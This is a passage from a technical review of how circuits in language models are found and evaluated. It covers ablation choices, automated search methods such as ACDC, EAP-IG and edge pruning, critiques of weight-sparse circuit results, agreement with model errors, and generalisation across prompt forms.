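More direct evidence comes from changing the ablation used for the score while keeping the circuits and the yardstick fixed. The share of pairs in which KL divergence scored the worse circuit as better rose from 18.0% with resample ablation to 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. Part of this increase is expected, since only resample ablation matches the yardstick. Still, it shows that the replacement values alone can change which circuit scores better.

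Geng and colleagues then tried to reverse the mistakes. They selected 100 pairs in which the score had ranked the worse circuit higher on two separate sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a percentage point. They left both circuits unchanged, restored some of the ablated connections to their normal values, and scored the pair again. They tried up to 50 selections of connections per pair, and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of them, the smallest level of restoration was enough, typically 17 connections.

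The result shows that these rankings depended on what the experimenter put in place of the missing signals. It is weaker evidence that the original replacements made the rankings wrong. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some selections might reverse a close ranking by chance, although requiring success on both sets of prompts makes this less likely. It would help to know how often the same search overturns correct rankings. Geng and colleagues point out that restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not have computed, and they don't propose restoration as a new score.

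Misranking matters most when a search uses the score to decide which connections to keep, because a better search would then only find circuits that score better. Geng and colleagues check the score against another behavioural measure, how often a circuit's answers agree with the model's. On most tasks, this includes agreement with the model's mistakes. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering the mechanism. Their results on the pretrained models therefore show that the score can be a poor guide to a circuit's behaviour, but they do not establish which of two circuits is closer to what the model computes.

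## Circuits found by optimising the score

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, which takes too long for most models and tasks. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, even when each head and each MLP is treated as a single node. Researchers therefore often use an algorithm to choose the connections, and it usually selects for the same kind of score that they later report as evidence for the circuit.

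### Methods of search

The simplest automatic method patches each connection from a counterfactual prompt and keeps the connection if the score changes by more than a threshold. ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) works backwards from the output and leaves each rejected connection ablated while it tests the others. This matters when two connections carry the same signal, an OR arrangement, because testing each with the other intact would reject both. ACDC rejects the first, then keeps the second because removing it as well changes the score. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two routes, and the order of testing determines which.

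Testing connections one at a time takes at least one run of the model for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once from the slope of a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. If a connection carries $z$ on the original prompt and $z'$ on the counterfactual prompt, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

$$(z' - z)\cdot \nabla L$$

where $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input, measured on the original prompt.

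The slope at one point can be misleading. Suppose the logit difference equals some activation $x$ up to a maximum of 1, and $x$ is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching lowers the difference from 1 to 0, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues propose, averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts. With five blends, at $x$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest. The average slope is 0.4, so the estimated fall is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, much closer to the true fall of 1.

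EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues chose connections by the size of their estimated effect, regardless of whether they helped or hurt the right answer. They note that keeping only the helpful connections would make the circuit perform better but discard components that matter because they hurt performance, such as the negative name movers in IOI.

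A third approach gives each part of the model an on/off switch, called a mask, and uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the switches on connections, while other methods put them on nodes. The search minimises a combination of two quantities:

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k$$

Here $k$ is the number of parts kept and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. The task loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, averaged over prompts, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. A mask that is either on or off has no useful slope, so the algorithm substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it updates the masks.

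### Why selection weakens the evidence

A search over thousands of parts may find a circuit that does well only on the prompts used in the search. Researchers can catch this by testing the circuit on new prompts. But new prompts of the same kind won't catch a circuit that performs the task differently from the full model. Deleting parts of a network changes what it computes, so choosing which parts to delete is a form of training. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, points to earlier work in which similar masks made untrained networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

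Here is a small example. Two components respond to the gender of a name in a prompt, and their effects on the model's choice between the words "is" and "when" cancel. The table gives the logit of "is" minus the logit of "when":

| | Male name | Female name |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | +2 | −2 |
| Component B | −2 | +2 |
| Full model (A + B) | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit with only A | +2 | −2 |

The full model has no preference. Replacing B's output with its average, which is zero, makes the circuit predict "is" after male names and "when" after female names. The circuit's cross-entropy on the choice between the two words is about 0.13, compared with 0.69 for the full model. The circuit passes the test on any number of new names, even though it performs a task that the full model doesn't.

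Researchers can optimise the replacement values as well. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, set each ablated component to the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss, and found smaller circuits with lower losses. They argue that this is the natural way to measure a component's importance. But a finished circuit's lower loss could come partly from constants that help with the task.

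A good score from a search still supports the third of the five claims, that the sub-network suffices for the preference when the rest of the model is ablated in the chosen way. It is much weaker evidence that the full model relies on that sub-network. To show that it does, researchers need tests that the search did not optimise.

### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used learned masks and then ran several such tests. They also changed the models. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron can take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each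 neuron can read from and write to only a few of the residual stream's entries, or channels.

They wrote 20 tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether earlier code made the variable a set or a string.

For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. A model that gave the right continuation a probability of 86% on every prompt would have this loss. Each node in their circuits is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads or writes one residual channel. They deleted a node by replacing its value with its average over the training data.

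They decided against taking the replacement activations from paired prompts. Both prompts in a ".add" pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them would leave the name intact. A circuit could then pass without including the part of the model that copies the name.

Besides optimising the masks, Gao and colleagues tuned the search's settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits to reduce its loss, but say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

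Averaged over the tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between nodes) at any given loss as circuits from dense models that predicted Python code about equally well. Some of the difference may follow from defining edges this way, because the same number of nodes would have many more edges in a dense model.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they ablated a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, the model did much worse on the task. This is useful evidence because the search rewarded circuits for performing the task on their own, not for impairing the model when removed. It shows that the model needs those nodes, but not that they do the same thing in the circuit as in the full model.

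### How one model closes a string

The researchers then studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code opens a string with a double quotation mark. The circuit closes it in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP become active. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
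2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of a double mark and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

The head's query appears to be a constant, so the last token doesn't need to contain any information about the string. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value across all the training text. This raised the model's loss by about 18% of the increase they saw when they set the query to zero, so the description is close but not exact.

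They also looked at what the nodes do outside the task. In ordinary training text, one node that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They describe this node as cherry-picked, and not all of the others have such a clear meaning. The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the network.

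### A prediction about longer lists

In the bracket-counting task, the model must decide whether to end a list with one closing bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, with two. Gao and colleagues found that one attention head detects opening brackets and averages that signal evenly over all the tokens so far. The size of the average indicates the nesting depth. A later head makes the model predict two closing brackets only if the average exceeds a threshold.

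An average is a poor way to count, so an extra opening bracket earlier in the code should raise the average and make a flat list look nested. When the researchers put unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model wrongly predicted two closing brackets.

Second, the model should treat a long nested list as flat, because two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in 10. As the lists got longer, the full model started to predict a single closing bracket for nested lists, and its errors tracked the activation that represents depth.

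These results are stronger evidence than the pruning score because the predictions came from the proposed algorithm, the prompts differed from those used in the search, and the errors occurred in the unpruned model. They are therefore evidence for the fourth claim, that the model runs a stated algorithm.

The second prediction is less specific than it first appears, because dense models of similar ability also failed on longer lists. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models, but it also means that a model could fail this way for other reasons, such as a general difficulty with long lists. The link between the errors and the depth signal is harder to explain in other ways.

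The account is also simplified. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the researchers considered redundant. They rescaled two activations to make up for some of the removed parts. They give reasons for thinking this harmless, but warn that rescaling can hide computations if used freely.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to train a sparse frontier model. They tried to connect their results to dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. This result, which they present as preliminary, shows that the translated signal can steer the dense model,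 but not that the dense model contains the same circuit.

### A nonsense task

In February 2026, Drori published a replication done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. He trained two-layer transformers on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. One task was to complete sentences like "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". He counted nodes instead of edges, and on two of the tasks the circuits were still smaller in all three sparse models than in the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, this held for only two of the sparse models, and the differences were smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

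Drori then changed the answers in the pronoun task. The circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to giving the assigned word a probability above 95%. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to make the assigned word likely among all words, not just more likely than the other assigned word. Reaching a similar loss on the original task took about ten nodes.

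The model presumably doesn't continue such sentences this way, so the circuit can't explain its behaviour. However, the nonsense circuit partly uses information the model already had. A model that predicts "he" and "she" must have information about the gender of names, and the search may only have had to route it to different words.

The real task needed fewer nodes than the nonsense task, so a circuit's size seems to be some evidence of whether the model has the behaviour. Researchers could use nonsense tasks as a baseline and put more trust in a circuit that is much smaller than those a search finds for behaviours the model lacks. One nonsense task isn't enough to determine how large the gap should be.

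Gao and colleagues considered whether mean ablation might put a model in an unnatural state. They argued that this should harm performance much more often than it helps, so circuits that pass the test are unlikely to pass because of it. That is reasonable for ablations chosen at random, but a pruning algorithm searches for ablations that give a good score, including those that do so by putting the model in an unnatural state.

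### Parts that change their function

Drori also compared activations in the circuits with activations in the full models. In the full model for the pronoun task, an attention head attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name. The circuit keeps none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gives the right pronoun without focusing attention on the name, because it keeps only value nodes that respond strongly to names and very weakly to other words.

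Some nodes had a different function in the circuit than in the full model. The second task was a simplified version of IOI, with sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In one circuit for it, a node's activation at the end of the prompt indicates the gender of the first name, and the circuit uses it to choose between "him" and "her". In the full model, the same node's activation at that position doesn't depend on the first name. Someone who looked only at the circuit would give the node a role it doesn't have in the model.

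Another of Drori's examples is less worrying. A node's activation is negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full model. It is higher on male names in both, so the ablation may only have shifted the node's activation on names by a constant.

### The wrong rule for pronouns

The prompts that Drori used to prune the IOI models always contained one male and one female name, so two rules give the right answer every time. The first is to use the pronoun that matches the first name, and the second is to use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The rules give different answers when both names are male, as in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where the first gives "him" and the second gives "her".

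When Drori considered only the probabilities of "him" and "her", one of the full models gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on mixed pairs and 0.81 on same-gender pairs. He pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender pairs. Guessing would give 0.5, so these circuits were consistently giving the answer that the second rule predicts, rather than just being confused by unfamiliar prompts.

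Drori concludes that the full model must have been using the first rule. That fits the 0.81 figure, but the model may also contain a weaker signal for the second rule, which would help on mixed pairs and hurt on same-gender ones. In that case, the failed circuits would be a real but minor part of the mechanism, though the search made them look like all of it. Pruning on both kinds of pair would have ruled out this mistake, but a researcher has to think of the competing rule first.

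### Amplification by normalisation

Part of the problem comes from the normalisation just before the logits. Removing a single head can slightly shrink the divisor, which scales up the remaining signals. Pruning removes most of the nodes, so the effect can be much larger.

Suppose a few nodes write a signal of 2 in favour of the right answer over the wrong one. If the divisor is 4 in the full model, those nodes add 0.5 to the logit difference. If pruning shrinks the divisor to 0.5, the same nodes add 4. In a two-way choice where nothing else contributes to the logit difference, that would raise the probability of the right answer from 62% to 98%. The circuit then seems to account for the model's confidence, although its nodes contributed only a little in the full model.

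To test this, Drori recorded the divisors from the full model and used them in the circuit. The search then needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. In the IOI model with the failures described above, fixing the divisors also produced circuits that did better on same-gender pairs, but in a smaller model it produced circuits that did worse, which surprised him. He had tuned the search settings separately for each model and task, then reused them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings could have affected a whole set of runs. In any case, fixing the divisors doesn't reliably solve the problem.

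Gao and colleagues rescale the logits of a finished circuit. This second kind of amplification can also turn a weak preference into a confident one, even if the divisors stay fixed.

### Replies and stricter ablations

Drori's models had two layers, while most of the original study's had eight, and they processed English stories instead of Python code. Unlike the original study, he used zero ablation, because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes with it. A commenter on his post reported that mean ablation usually gave them smaller circuits than zero ablation.

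The nonsense result might therefore be weaker under the original procedure. But the underlying problem can arise without zero ablation. In the two-component example, replacing B with its mean created a preference that the full model lacked.

Gao and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* makes the same claims as the original, although they may have submitted it before the replication appeared.

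Drori criticises the pruning, not the sparse training. His criticisms affect the comparison of circuit sizes more than any other original result, because it depends entirely on pruning. They affect the bracket-counting predictions much less, since the researchers tested those in the full model.

It is not obvious how to measure what pruning misses. Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one hurt the full model, and found that his circuits contained few of the top 20. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no clear meaning. He suspects they mainly keep other activations in their normal range, so he doesn't fully trust this measure either.

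Another commenter had seen similar problems in a different kind of pruning, and suggested not ablating everything outside the circuit. An experimenter would instead ablate a random selection of the outside nodes, or let an adversary, meaning a second search, choose the selection that does the most damage. If $C$ is the circuit and $S$ is the set of outside nodes to ablate, the adversarial version scores the circuit by

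$$\max_{S \,\subseteq\, \text{outside } C} \text{Loss}(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})$$

This would catch the false circuit in the two-component example, which keeps A and depends on B being removed. An adversary would leave B running, which cancels the preference and returns the loss to 0.69. Random ablation would leave B running half the time, giving an average loss of about 0.41. Both losses are well above the 0.15 target. The test would also tend to penalise an IOI circuit that omits the negative name movers, because an adversary could leave them running while ablating other heads. The commenter adds that there would be no need to fix the normalisation, presumably because a circuit could no longer depend on everything else being absent.

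A test with an unrestricted adversary may be too strict, because the adversary could make a faithful circuit fail on one prompt by finding a combination of small, irrelevant effects. The commenter's method therefore makes the adversary choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. On the worst inputs, the circuits for IOI and for completing Python documentation failed to match the model's output.

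Drori suggests building a better test of faithfulness into the pruning itself, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

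## Model errors and unfamiliar prompts

GPT-2 small sometimes gets an IOI prompt wrong. For example, after "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", it scores "Courtney" above "Sara". A circuit that discounts the repeated name would give "Sara", the correct answer, so it doesn't explain why the model scores "Courtney" higher.

A model's errors help distinguish a circuit that explains the model from one that only solves the task, but they are too rare to affect an average score much. In one test, GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong, so a circuit that never made a mistake would have matched its answers on 99.1% of the prompts.

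### Agreement on right and wrong answers

That test comes from Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, who scored circuits separately on the prompts that the model gets right and the prompts that it gets wrong. They gave each prompt a candidate set, which is a fixed list of possible answers, and counted the candidate with the highest logit as the answer. If $M(x)$ is the model's answer to prompt $x$, $C(x)$ the circuit's answer and $y(x)$ the right one, the two scores are

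$$A_{\text{ok}} = P\big(C(x)=M(x) \mid M(x)=y(x)\big), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P\big(C(x)=M(x) \mid M(x)\neq y(x)\big)$$

To agree on an error, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model.

In IOI, the candidates are the two names. In the docstring task, the prompt is a Python function with partly written documentation, and a small transformer has to predict the next argument from 14 candidates. Zhang and colleagues also used subtraction problems and multiple-choice science questions (ARC) from the MIB benchmark, with models of up to eight billion parameters. They left out the greater-than task because earlier work had found no errors on it.

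These are the IOI results under mean ablation. The agreement on right answers is the study's error agreement plus its reported gap between the two.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness score | Agreement on right answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
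| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits reproduce fewer than half of the model's errors, which a faithfulness score of 0.956 doesn't show. Choosing at random between the two candidates would reproduce half. The circuits do worse than that because they usually give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one.

The three automatic searches selected circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, so their objective didn't reward circuits for correcting the model's mistakes. Errors made up only about 1% of the prompts used in the searches, which may be part of the reason the circuits matched wrong answers less often than right ones. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared when Gemma-2 2B answered the harder ARC questions, where 38% of the search examples were errors. There, a circuit with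 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

A follow-up with ACDC on IOI increased the weight of errors in the search to half of the total. Average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Close calls

Many errors may have margins so narrow that a small discrepancy in the circuit's logits can reverse them. This would also reverse correct answers with equally narrow margins. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with prompts that the model answered correctly by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits.

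This accounts for some of the gaps on ARC. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of those in the matched pairs. It reproduced 54.9% of errors, so the errors were no harder to reproduce than similarly close right answers. On the easier questions, Gemma still had gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points at several circuit sizes. The subtraction result is weak evidence either way, because only 20 of the 56 errors had a match.

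On IOI, 805 of the 884 errors had a match, and large gaps remained. Wang and colleagues' circuit matched 94.9% of the close right answers but only 14.8% of the close errors. The gap for EAP-IG narrowed from 57 to 40 percentage points.

However, matching on margin doesn't rule out a constant bias. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 0.3 on one prompt and the wrong name by 0.3 on another. A circuit that adds 1 to the right name's lead on every prompt would preserve the first answer and reverse the second. That circuit would need a fixed correction to its output, not more heads. Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility when they tried to repair the circuit.

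### Repairing the IOI circuit

The repair started from Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, each acting at one specified position. The search could add rules that each restore one head's normal output at one kind of position, such as the right name or the last word. At each step, it used gradients to shortlist rules from 3,574 possibilities, then tested the resulting circuits directly. It rewarded agreement on errors, and penalised added rules and any loss of more than half a percentage point on right answers.

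The final circuit had 63 extra rules. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model answered wrongly, the circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 points, to 98.9%. The repaired circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers, so the repair barely changed overall agreement, which rose from 98.6% to 98.7%.

Adding random rules of a similar kind gave between 17% and 41% agreement on errors, with a median of 29%, so some of the improvement comes from restoring almost any part of the model. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name by a fixed amount gave only 20.4%, at the same level of agreement on right answers, so a constant bias doesn't explain most of the missing errors.

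The repair also increased agreement under resample ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on right answers. This is probably the best evidence that the added outputs belong in the circuit, because the search had used only mean ablation and so didn't optimise for this result. The repair's negative effect on right answers is less certain. On another 5,200 prompts it was a drop of 0.85 points, above the limit the researchers had set.

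Zhang and colleagues then traced the 137 recovered errors and found that many depend on which object is being given. They replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from a prompt about a snack, which restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the same replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So a word like "bone" seems to affect how strongly the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The experiments don't show which property of the object matters.

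A second cause involves five heads in the first layer, which act on the correct name. Their outputs change the keys that later heads use to find that name. Inserting only those changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The three-step algorithm refers only to names and repetition, so it includes neither influence. When the original circuit receives the altered S-inhibition signal, it also chooses the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts, so Wang and colleagues' heads still contribute substantially to these errors. The circuit lacked some of the input to those heads. The tracing doesn't cover the 56 errors that the repaired circuit still doesn't reproduce.

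### Circuits that did reproduce errors

On the docstring task, where the model gets 35% of prompts wrong, one circuit matched errors slightly more often than right answers:

| Docstring circuit, mean ablation | Faithfulness score | Agreement on right answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Random guessing among 14 candidates would match about 7% of errors, so 69.4% is well above chance. The manual circuit matches about half as many errors but has a better faithfulness score.

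A small gap between the two kinds of agreement isn't good in itself. Under resample ablation, the manual circuit's gap fell from 41 points to 8, mostly because it matched far fewer right answers.

Agreement on errors can also rise without any improvement in the circuit. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the harder ARC questions, Zhang and colleagues added a fitted correction to the score of each answer letter. Agreement on errors rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on right answers also rose, but the circuit's components did not change. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

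*RESCUE* (2026) instead looked directly for the components behind the errors. It located circuits on prompts that models got wrong, then ablated them on 100 reworded versions of the prompts. Accuracy rose for all ten combinations of model and error pattern, by an average of 15 points for Qwen3-8B and 46 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. So the components also contributed to the errors when the prompts were reworded, though the size of the effect varied widely.

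### The worst prompts

In their 2024 search for the worst inputs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits on a million pairs of prompts each. One prompt in each pair was the input, and the other supplied the replacement activations. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's:

| Circuit | Mean, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs | Mean, unmatched pairs | Worst, unmatched pairs |
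|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The two prompts in a matched IOI pair mention the same place and object, but in an unmatched pair these can differ too. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unmatched test on the grounds that Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the place or object. But the test is more demanding than the original researchers' evaluation, and the worst failures differ from those on matched pairs. On unmatched pairs, the IOI circuit's top word was usually "them" rather than a name.

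The matched failures are harder to dismiss. In one prompt, Brandon and Rachel are at the garden, and the text ends with "Rachel gave a kiss to". The model's top answer is "Brandon", while the circuit favors "Rachel" by a wide margin. In all ten of the worst matched cases listed in the study, the model is right and the circuit repeats the subject. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, with the circuit usually right and the model wrong.

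Such cases are rare. The divergence was below 2.5 on 99% of matched IOI pairs. They also weren't entirely random, since the divergence was especially high on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but they didn't test this. Their prompts used only eight objects, and a basketball appeared in several of the worst cases too. Zhang and colleagues' tracing makes it more plausible that objects matter, but it doesn't specifically support the romantic explanation.

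The greater-than circuit performed much better. Even on its ten worst matched pairs, its most likely answers were all late enough to be correct.

### New sentence forms

All of those prompts follow the original templates. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the form of the sentence in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one version, they added "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, so both names appear twice. In another, they mentioned Mary three times. The three-step algorithm gives no answer for either version, so a circuit that ran it should fail.

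| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit with extra connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model's logit difference in favor of "Mary" fell, but the circuit's did not. With three mentions, the circuit's logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit keeps the duplicate-token heads' output only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the ablation replaces their output with an average, so the later heads receive a signal about only one of the two repeats. To decide where to keep the output, an experimenter has to know which name is the subject, which reveals the answer. The problem doesn't appear on the original prompts because only one name repeats.

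Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits on the changed prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with extra connections from the later mentions of "Mary", and concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That conclusion fits the heads, but it fits the algorithm less well. When two names are repeated, some component has to select which one to suppress. Nainani and colleagues point to a previous-token head that mostly attends to whichever name came first, but this mechanism isn't one of the algorithm's three steps.

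More recent tests cover larger models and more kinds of change. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a separate circuit on each of several versions of a task, then tested it on the others. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections. The table gives some of their faithfulness scores for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Circuit found on | Two people | Extra sentence | Three people | Letters for names |
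|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Extra sentence | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Three people | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Letters for names | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The last version replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The circuit for two people did much worse on this version than the circuit found on it, and that second circuit did much worse than the first on the prompts used to find the first.

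Surprisingly, the table shows that on prompts about three people, the circuit found on letters scored higher (0.67) than the circuit found on those prompts (0.56). A low score can therefore mean either that the search missed useful connections or that the model works differently. GPT-2 small also gets only 61% of the three-person prompts right, so there is less behaviour for a circuit to explain.

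Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the one found on the target prompts by more than they would expect from resampling those prompts. They compared 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. Four of those seven were IOI pairs, and circuits failed to transfer in either direction between names and letters in all three models.

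The other three involved a task in which a prompt lists what is in each of eight boxes and then asks about one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit found on last-box questions scored 0.93 on them. The last-box circuit did not fail on first-box questions. By contrast, circuits for sums written in three different ways all scored at least 0.96 on one another's prompts.

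Rai and colleagues take failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that the model uses different mechanisms. Some of these failures were narrow, such as a shortfall of 5.9 points where resampling could account for 5.3. The two circuits in each of the seven pairs shared 30% to 48% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same data and under 3% for random ones, so the mechanisms probably overlap a good deal. Even a low overlap wouldn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because different connections can compute the same thing.

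A circuit can score well on mixed prompts even if the model handles them with separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues combined IOI with a task in which GPT-2 small continues a repeated list of names. A circuit found on the lists alone scored −0.47 on IOI, and one found on IOI alone scored 0.24 on the lists. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture scored 0.63 on both, but its connections came almost entirely from the two separate circuits.

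### Circuits claimed only for their own prompts

Researchers can reply that they proposed a circuit only for the prompts they studied. This is a reasonable defence against many of the transfer results, and Nainani and colleagues themselves note that there is no prior reason to expect a circuit to work on other prompts. The defence doesn't apply to the missing errors or the worst matched pairs, because those prompts came from the task's usual templates.

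The defence also narrows the claim. A circuit can still suffice for the preference on 15 templates, regardless of how the model behaves on other prompts. But an algorithm that discounts repeated names implies predictions about any sentence containing names. If researchers withdraw those predictions, they lose a way to test whether the model discounts repeated names or avoids the subject of the last clause. Similarly, the pruned pronoun circuits that failed on same-gender names had looked correct on the prompts used to find them.

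It is also unclear how narrow the claim should be. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found different circuits for different agreement templates. They point out that the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited, and conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

Rai and colleagues propose using the mechanism to decide which prompts belong together. Their method estimates which connections matter for each prompt, groups prompts with similar estimates, and searches for a circuit in each group. It largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. On the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers also set the number of groups within a task themselves.

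Drawing boundaries this way can be circular. If a circuit's scope is whatever prompts it explains, no prompt can count against it. Researchers must be able to state the scope before they test the circuit, for example as all sentences in which exactly one of two names repeats.

Researchers can also justify a broader claim about a circuit by showing that it predicts what the model does on other kinds of prompts. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located circuits on arithmetic problems written in numerals, then measured how much models used them on problems written in words. This measurement predicted correct answers on the worded problems at least as well as classifiers trained on thousands of examples. Models that didn't use the circuit almost always failed on the worded problems, but using it didn't guarantee a right answer.

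## Different circuits with the same score

Researchers who search for a circuit usually report the one the search returned. But another circuit that shares few of its parts may do just as well on the same test, and then the score gives no reason to prefer either. A minimal example comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

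### Two paths to one output

Suppose a network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs A OR B, which always equals X. The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit, and ablation sets everything outside the circuit to 0. With B ablated, the output is A OR 0, which is still X, and the same holds with A ablated. So every circuit except the empty one matches the network on every input.

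Preferring smaller circuits eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

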